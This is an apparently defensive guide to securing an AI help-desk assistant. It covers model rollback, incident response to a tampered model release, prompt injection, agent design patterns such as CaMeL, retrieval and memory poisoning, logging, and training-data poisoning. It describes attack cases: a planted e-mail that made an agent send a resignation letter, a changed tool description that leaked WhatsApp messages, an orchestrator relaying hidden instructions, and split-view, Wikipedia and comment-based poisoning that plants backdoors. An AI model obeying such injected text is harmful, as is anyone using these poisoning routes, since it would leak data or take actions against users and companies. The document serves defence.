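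Such tests have a statistical limit. If the new version makes no serious mistakes on 300 representative tickets, the team can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1% (three divided by the number of tickets). At 2,000 tickets a month, that still allows up to about 20 serious mistakes. Finding a backdoor requires the specialised methods for examining trained models.

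API providers retire old models, so customers eventually have to change versions. The inventory should include each model's announced retirement date, and the team should test the replacement while both versions are available. If the provider hosts the company's fine-tuned model, that may be retired too, and the team will need its copy of the tickets to train a new one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends being ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems. The alternative could be a second provider or a downloaded model that has already passed the same tests.

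### Rolling back, and why nobody can patch the weights

The team should keep at least one earlier version of any model it hosts. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. The archive should also include the system prompt, settings and chat template, because the old model may behave differently with new ones. The serving software should stay current, because restoring an old version of vLLM along with the old model could reopen the flaw from February 2026. The team should therefore check in advance that the old model runs on current software.

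Rollback matters more for a model than for ordinary software because a patch to the weights also affects inputs the model already handled correctly. Much of the work in each of a model's many layers is multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. Suppose the result for one input, *k*, needs to change by *d*. The smallest change to *W* that achieves this is adding *d kᵀ/(k·k)*, where *k·k* is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *k*. But this also changes the result for every other input *x* by *d* times *(k·x)/(k·k)*. If that fraction is 0.3 for some harmless input, the layer applies 30% of the correction to it. The side effect is zero only if *k·x* is zero, which means the two inputs have nothing in common by this measure. That is unusual in a language model, where the same weights handle all kinds of text.

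This example also assumes that the engineers know which input causes the fault. With a backdoor they usually don't, because only the attacker knows the trigger. They can instead train the model further on correct examples, but that changes many weights, so they have to repeat all their tests. If somebody discovers the trigger, ordinary code can block tickets that contain it. That protects the application until a better model is ready, although the backdoor stays in the weights.

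### A suspect model at the help desk

Suppose the publisher of the help desk's model announces that a thief took over its account and distributed an altered version 2.3 for nine days. The publisher does not yet know what the thief changed. The team searches its inventory and finds that it installed the altered files six days ago. The hashes matched at the time because the thief had also replaced the ones on the publisher's page.

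The team first disables the accounts the assistant uses for password resets and diagnostic commands, and cuts the server off from the network. The NSA and its partners recommend preparing a way to disconnect all inbound connections at once. Staff take over the tickets. The server stays on for now because turning it off would erase its memory, which is the only place some malware leaves traces.

Next, the team preserves the evidence before anyone cleans up. It copies the server's memory and disk, the complete model folder, and the application and firewall logs to storage that nobody can alter. The attacker in the October LiteLLM case deleted records of the release, which made the investigation harder. The team also keeps the suspect weights, because without them nobody can find out later whether they contain a backdoor. The team should also be careful with its own checks. After the LiteLLM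 attack, starting Python to see which version of LiteLLM was installed would have run the malware again, so people had to remove the malware's files by other means first.

If there are enough people, the team should revoke keys at the same time. Since the altered model may have run code, the team has to assume that the attacker has every password and key the server could read. It cancels the most powerful ones first, then tries each old key to confirm that it no longer works. In May, LiteLLM's old master key would still have worked. The team also blocks the hashes of the altered files and stops accepting the publisher's signatures until the publisher has replaced its signing key.

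What the team can restore depends on where the fault is. The last two rows cover faults that a stolen account would not explain but the same investigation might uncover.

| What the investigation finds | What the team restores |
|---|---|
| Malicious code in the weights file or beside it | A newly built server with version 2.2 |
| An altered chat template | Version 2.2 with its own template |
| Altered weights | Version 2.2, if its hashes match the inventory |
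| A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data | A model from another developer, because version 2.2 may have the same backdoor |
| A poisoned ticket in the company's own fine-tuning data | The publisher's clean original, fine-tuned again without that ticket |

Until the team knows the cause, it should plan for the case in the first row and rebuild the server, even if the files look clean. Version 2.2 could then answer questions again within a day or so.

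Undoing six days of the assistant's work takes longer. The team compares each password reset in the logs with the record of the identity check and contacts the account's owner if anything is missing. It examines the laptops on which the assistant ran commands and warns employees who may have followed its advice. It also marks all tickets that version 2.3 answered, so nobody uses them to fine-tune the next model. The account for password resets should stay disabled until the team has checked every reset from those six days.

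## Limiting what the component can read and do

A model with the right hashes and no hidden code can still do harm if it follows an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection, such as hiding a command on a web page that the help-desk assistant opens, requires no password or access to the training data.

### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

The name alludes to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to a database. A carelessly written program builds an instruction by pasting a visitor's text into it, for example to find the tickets under a name typed into a form. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the instruction with a gap where the name belongs, and the database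 interprets the instruction before it processes the name. The database then only compares whatever the visitor typed with the names it has stored.

A language model has no such gap. The application joins the system prompt, the ticket and the web page into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the ticket begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only a tendency to follow them.

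In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He prefers to call the model a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

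Model developers have said much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one attack the model found, a planted e-mail contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the letter instead. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

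A month later, Anthropic reported that no attack on its model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). This is real progress, but the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% (three divided by 129, at 95% confidence), even if the scenarios resemble what attackers will try. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found no fully robust model. The most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget.

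### What a filter that catches 99% of attacks is worth

Many products try to recognise hidden instructions before the model reads them. If such a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

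Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured success rates with those this formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The measurements come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the two newest models. The tests differ, so the rows are not a fair ranking.

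| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38% after 10; 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Practically 100% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% after 15 |

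The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is likely to be working on a hard one. But the rates keep rising with more attempts, so the rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can try all week. The rates also depend on the environment. Opus 4.6, which failed so often with a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

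Testing against a fixed list of attacks also misses how attackers learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. That suits a test of whether a defence works at all, though a less determined attacker would probably give up sooner.

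An attacker who has practised on a private copy of the help desk's open model might need to send only one ticket. Blocking suspicious phrases helps little because, as David C points out, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an e-mail from 2025 that looked like an ordinary follow-up about a company reorganisation and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

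Filters and better training are still worth having when they add little expense or work. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. Filters also raise false alarms. At 2,000 tickets a month, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless tickets creates 20 extra cases for the staff.

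If a permission forbids an action, the three-hundredth attempt fails just like the first, because the permission doesn't depend on probabilities. A bug in the operating system may let someone get around the permission, but programmers can find and fix it.

Ordinary code that checks the model's output can work almost as well if developers can specify what it should look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that revised its strategy after each response. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the tests used a few planted secrets, and code can recognise a known password more easily than a paraphrase of an employee's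 ticket about medical leave.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant can read private data, can be influenced by untrusted text, and can send information out. Willison called this the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. OpenAI uses a similar method from conventional security, looking for a "source" that lets an attacker influence a system and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

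Microsoft Copilot had all three. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let a single e-mail make the assistant send a user's files to an outsider. The model read the stranger's e-mail and the user's request in one context, as the same kind of tokens. Copilot did not isolate outside mail from the user's files. If it had handled the e-mail in a separate session without access to those files, the e-mail's instruction could still have confused the model, but the model would have had no files to send.

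Some of the ways an assistant can send data out are easy to overlook. Even an assistant that only looks things up on the web can do it, because a web address can contain text and the site's owner sees every address that visitors request. A reply to a ticket can also send data out if the ticket came from a supplier. OpenAI built a check called Safe Url into ChatGPT that is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks whether to send it, or blocks the transmission.

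The help desk could split its assistant into two parts. The first part can open web pages but can't read tickets. It receives only a product name and an error code, which ordinary code copies from fixed fields in the ticket form. The second part reads the ticket and the first part's findings, but has no network access. It can read only tickets from the same author, so its reply can't reveal other employees' secrets. Some searches will fail with this design. For example, an employee who describes a strange noise from a laptop has no error code to enter, so a person will have to do that search.

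This split protects confidentiality, but a fraudulent password reset harms the company without sending any data out. For such actions, David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A supplier cannot reset an employee's password, so an assistant that has just read a supplier's e-mail should not be able to either. Application code can enforce this by recording who wrote each piece of text in the session and withdrawing permissions accordingly. The assistant regains them only in a new session that does not contain the text.

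### What each limit prevents and what it costs

Several other limits follow the same approach. None covers every attack, and each costs somebody time.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it does not prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code treats the model's output as untrusted | A reset without an identity check, or a command outside a permitted list | A permitted command at the wrong moment; bad advice in plain words | Programmers define a fixed form for every action |
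| Separate credentials for each task | One malicious ticket that resets many accounts | Misuse of the one account that the ticket concerns | A service has to issue and withdraw short-lived keys |
| Private data, untrusted text and outgoing channels stay apart | Theft of data | Harmful actions that send nothing out | Some questions need a person |
| A person confirms serious actions | Rare actions that a careful person would refuse | Whatever a tired person approves | Delay and staff time |
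| Commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment | Damage to the server and to files from other tickets | Misuse of anything inside the sandbox | Set-up work and slower answers |
| The network allows only listed sites | Connections to the attacker's own server | Data sent through a listed site where anyone can post | Someone has to maintain the list |

Treating output as untrusted means handling it like text from a stranger on the web, because a stranger may have determined its content. If the assistant's output becomes part of a database query, the code should use a parameterised query, or a prompt injection can become an SQL injection. If a staff member's browser displays the output, the code should first remove scripts and links to unknown sites.

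Separate credentials limit the damage one mistake can do. After ordinary code has checked the caller's identity, it can issue a key that can reset that caller's password once and expires after five minutes, so the model never holds a key for all accounts. OpenAI similarly advises users of its browser agent to leave it logged out of websites unless the task requires a login, and to ask for one specific task instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

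Limiting how much a component can do also helps. OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive that worker, so the employer's software caps the refunds. The help desk could likewise stop automatic resets after ten in an hour and hand the rest to staff. An attacker could then use automatic resets to take over at most ten accounts an hour.

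Human confirmation loses its effectiveness faster in practice than any other measure in the table, though it looks the safest. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If each of the help desk's 2,000 monthly tickets needed three confirmations, the staff would face 300 on each of 20 working days, or about one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour day, which is too many for anyone to read carefully. The company should therefore ask for confirmation only when an action is serious and hard to undo, and let code decide the rest. Code should also write the confirmation request, showing the exact command and the name of the laptop, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any description the model writes.

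Approval can also fail when a tool changes after somebody has approved it. An agent learns what its tools do by reading short descriptions. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with a tool described as offering a random fact of the day, as SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts. The tool later changed its own description, and the new text made the assistant send the user's WhatsApp messages to an outsider through a tool the user already trusted. A company can record a hash of every tool description and, if one changes, disable that tool until someone has read the new description.

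The assistant can run commands in a sandbox, where mistakes do little damage. The help desk could create a new sandbox for each ticket and delete it afterwards, so nothing an attacker leaves behind reaches the next ticket. The sandbox should contain no passwords, and its network access should go through the same list of permitted sites as everything else. An open connection and an administrator's key in a settings file would remove most of the isolation. Some diagnostics have to run on the employee's own laptop, where only the limits on the diagnostic account apply.

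### Fixing the plan before the model reads untrusted text

Instead of only limiting what a manipulated model can do, developers can choose its actions before it reads anything an attacker wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and say that agents built this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

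In the strictest design, the action selector, the model only translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the result. This suits password problems, where the actions might be "start the reset procedure" and "pass to staff". In plan-then-execute, the model lists its steps before carrying them out. Text it reads along the way can't add a step, but it can change what a step contains. If the plan is to read today's calendar and e-mail it to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the e-mail's wording but not its recipient.

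A third design, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model that may return only a very simple answer, such as yes or no. The help desk could use it to find all tickets about one printer. A malicious ticket could then affect only whether it was included in the results. Context minimisation guards against malicious users by deleting the user's message once the software has turned it into, for example, a database query, so the model that writes the reply never receives the original wording.

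The other two designs use two models. In the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing their contents, which can still be wrong. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes, a hidden instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send Bob's document there.

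Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025 to address this gap. It uses the sixth design, in which the model writes its plan as a program. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to send the printer guide to the person who requested it in ticket 4127.

1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the ticket, find the requester's address, fetch the guide, send it to the address.
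2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of the ticket without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the result has the form of an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came out of the ticket, so it counts as untrusted too.
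5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code looks at the labels and either allows or denies the call. Here it might allow any employee's address and ask the staff member about an unknown one.

A malicious ticket can therefore influence the address but cannot add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two separate protections. The fixed program protects the control flow (which tools run, and in what order), and the labels protect the data flow (which values reach which tool).

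Reports on CaMeL agree that it blocks attacks well but disagree on how much it reduces performance on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo, the usual test, contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling e-mail, banking and travel bookings, along with hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on this test with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL and found no successful attacks in 629 cases, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

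*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a version of AgentDojo that the researchers adapted for such systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it, averaged over five models. On a second test, with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers first had to document exactly what each tool returns. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn against reading this as immunity, since the attacks in the test may not have been strong enough.

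They also found how the remaining attacks got through. In one demonstration, an orchestrating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers closed this gap by passing instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the labels attached. After this change, no attack in the test succeeded, and the share of completed tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. The two-part help desk has the same kind of boundary where findings from the web pass to the part that reads tickets.

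CaMeL also requires people to write its policies and keep them up to date, and every case that a policy cannot settle becomes another confirmation request. The architecture does not check facts, so if a web page gives the wrong menu setting for a printer, CaMeL will deliver that setting to the employee by an approved route.

The help desk could use different designs for different jobs. The action selector suits password resets, because there are only a few possible actions and a mistake would be serious. CaMeL suits sending documents. Neither suits troubleshooting a laptop well, because the result of one diagnostic command often determines which one to run next, so nobody can write the whole plan in advance. For that job, the company could let the model choose freely among commands that only read, and have a person run any command that changes the laptop.

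### Poisoned documents and memories

An assistant that looks things up in a document store also depends on what people have put there. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the employee's question the same way and adds the closest passages, perhaps five, to the model's input.

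To poison the store, an attacker has to write a passage that ranks among those five for a certain question and that the model then bases its answer on. A large store offers little protection, because even one false page among 20,000 makes up a fifth of what the assistant reads on the subject if the system selects it as one of the five passages. The attacker can make a high rank more likely by choosing a question that few other pages answer and wording the page like the question.

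Filters for hidden instructions may miss such a page, because it may contain only a statement that callers from a certain branch office have already proved their identity. The company should therefore keep rules about verifying identity out of the document store. If ordinary code performs the identity check, the reset will fail for unverified callers regardless of what is written in the wiki.

Some agents save notes to memory between sessions, such as which laptop an employee uses. If an agent reads a malicious web page in March and saves a false note because of it, the note can affect an answer in May, after the page has disappeared. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point has reported that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions.

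The most useful control is on who can write. For the help desk, that could mean the following rules:

- A new or changed wiki page enters the assistant's index only after a second employee has approved it.
- Text from customers and suppliers goes into a separate index, and the assistant sees the author's name with each passage.
- The assistant cannot save a note in a session in which it has read a web page or an outsider's ticket.
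- Each employee has separate notes, so a false note from one person's session cannot affect another's.
- Notes expire after 90 days unless someone confirms them.

These rules make the assistant slower to learn. A fix that an employee finds on a web page will not enter its memory until somebody writes it up for the wiki. The rules also don't protect against two dishonest employees who approve each other's pages, or against a thief who has two employees' passwords, so every passage and note needs a record of who wrote it, who approved it and when. If somebody finds a false page, the company can remove everything from the same author and use the logs to find the employees who received the false answer.

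The assistant should also search only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Otherwise the index lets people get around the wiki's permissions, even if no attacker has written anything. For example, an employee could find out about next month's redundancies by asking the assistant.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

Investigators can trace an action to the text that caused it only if the log records both. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools and APIs. Each entry should record the ticket number, an identifier for every document in the model's input, the exact command or request, and the decision of each check.

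Storing the text of each model call costs little. If each ticket leads to ten calls with 100 kilobytes of text each, 2,000 tickets a month produce about two gigabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem. The company can let a few people read the full text, give everyone else only the list of actions, and delete the text after a fixed period. But if that period is too short, the text will be gone by the time somebody reports a page planted months before.

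David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool or API calls can reveal one at an early stage. This is a further advantage of hard limits. When a permission blocks an action, it also leaves a record that something attempted it, whereas a filter that misses an attack records nothing unusual. The help desk could sort its alarms by how certain the evidence is:

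| What the log shows | What happens |
|---|---|
| The assistant requests a reset for someone other than the caller | Code refuses, suspends the session and alerts the staff on duty |
| The assistant opens a decoy document that no real task requires | The same |
| The assistant tries to reach a site that is not on the list | Code refuses; a third attempt in one session suspends it |
| Several tickets from one author lead to refused actions | Staff answer this author's tickets until someone has read them |
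| The assistant performs twice as many resets as in a normal week | Someone checks a sample the same day |

The first two events should almost never occur by accident, so an automatic stop will rarely inconvenience anyone. The others can have innocent explanations. A new printer model could lead the assistant to the manufacturer's unlisted website, and many people forget their passwords over the summer holidays. The team should run these rules for a few weeks without automatic action and count how often they go off, because staff who receive 50 false alarms a day will ignore a real one too.

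A quick response also makes the filters more useful. A filter that misses 1% of attacks gives an attacker with 300 independent attempts a 95% chance of success. If the code suspends an author after five suspicious tickets, the chance falls to about 5%. An attacker can get around this limit by using several accounts, or by practising elsewhere until the first real attempt works. The log may then contain no warning before the attack, so the limits on the assistant's own accounts have to work without one.

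## How manipulated text enters a training set, and how to verify what was collected

Permissions limit the damage a poisoned model can do, but keeping poison out of its training data is up to whoever collects the data. Some attacks exploit the way people distribute data sets, and these have fairly simple fixes. It is much harder to stop an attacker who publishes text on the open web and waits for a crawler to collect it.

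### Pages that change after a data set lists them

Many large image data sets contain no images. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures from the original sites. This avoids copyright and privacy problems and saves storage, since the pictures for LAION-5B, a list with five billion entries, take up several hundred terabytes. But a user may download a picture years after the maintainer saw it, and by then the address may lead to something else. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

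The attacker buys a domain, the name of a website, after its owner has stopped paying for it. The attacker can then choose which images the site sends out, but cannot change the captions in the list. The researchers checked every domain in ten data sets in 2022. Depending on the data set, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest share in the oldest data set, from 2010. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

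To find out whether anybody still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each data set and logged the requests. They answered each request for a picture with an error message, so nobody received altered data. They counted only computers that requested at least 90% of a data set's pictures on these domains, and found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

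They also tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter that relied on the model marked 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

If the maintainer computes a hash of each picture when compiling the list, the downloading program can discard any picture that has changed since. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for five billion pictures need only 160 gigabytes. By the time the final version of the paper appeared in 2024, the maintainers of six data sets, including LAION-400M, had released hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

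The check is optional because it discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 data set, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many site owners resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A user who required matching hashes would lose 62% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it.

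The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large data set released in the previous decade lacked these checks. They compared the problem to SQL injection, which also has a complete defence that programmers do not always use. Three data sets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

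Text corpora built from Common Crawl largely avoid this problem, because developers download the archive's saved copy of each page instead of visiting the page again. The saved copy can still contain manipulated text if an attacker had changed the page before the crawler visited.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. At the time of the study, it took a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

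A Wikipedia snapshot takes nearly a day, and the program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using public records of earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict when it would reach an article to within about an hour on average. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of corrections had taken more than an hour. From the prediction errors and correction times, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, with a maximum of 25.3%. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on suspicious addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

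Wikipedia could make the timing of its snapshots unpredictable by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a false edit would be online for about a tenth of that period, and roughly 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. This assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts.

Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they undo from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. A developer can get much of the benefit without Wikipedia's help by using a month-old snapshot and leaving out every edit that editors have since undone.

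Both measures depend on somebody noticing the false edit. An attacker can choose an article that few people read, or a language with few editors, and a small error there may stay online for years.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments automatically, has no access to any developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in a finished corpus as the product of three probabilities:

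P(included) = P(the page accepts a comment) × P(the comment reaches the extracted text) × P(the page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The second and third probabilities apply only to attempts that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%.

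The researchers posted nothing on real sites. To estimate the second probability, they replaced the existing comments on saved pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a program that extracts text from HTML. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common comment software in their sample, to confirm that a posted comment appears in a page's code. To estimate the third, they used the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining corpus.

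In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many documents into the corpus. The table shows what happens to those pages at each stage of the pipeline.

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
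| The comment reaches the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, blocked addresses and the like | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the attempts fail immediately because there is nowhere to comment, so the attacker has to post only about 6,500 comments, which an automated program can do.

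The filters provide little protection because they judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds to help them get through, but the pass rate did not rise significantly.

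The paper's estimate of the first probability is probably too high because it counts every page with a comment section as open to injection. Many sites require an account, and many have moderators or spam filters that a saved page does not show. In a separate count in the appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections (23%) had a form that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and inserting 250 documents would require about 820,000 attempts. An attacker who registers accounts or chooses pages carefully would need fewer. The result also depends on one set of data filters, and the companies that train the largest models may use different crawlers and stricter rules.

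It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment, because a comment of a few dozen words is only a small part of most pages.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. However, an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to poison that much. The comparison is more useful for showing how little of a modern corpus comes from well-guarded sources. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora.

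### Why advertisements failed as a route

Anyone can also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text from an advertiser. In 92.9% of the slots, the page's code contained only an empty placeholder, which a visitor's browser fills by running a script. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

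The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that ran the pages' scripts. With the scripts running, 75.9% of the slots contained an advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code. The study covered only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. A sponsored article, which the site's owner approves and publishes like any other, would reach the crawler as ordinary text.

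### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of text, each in more than 250 pages that had passed all the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting the pages removed almost all strange-looking text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, and answers that repeated the question word for word survived in 1.0%. A third attack paired a trigger with an answer to a harmful request. The harmful answers survived in 70% of the pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so an attacker would need about 15 times as many pages. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim. Rewriting therefore helps against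 backdoors with unusual triggers but does little against propaganda.

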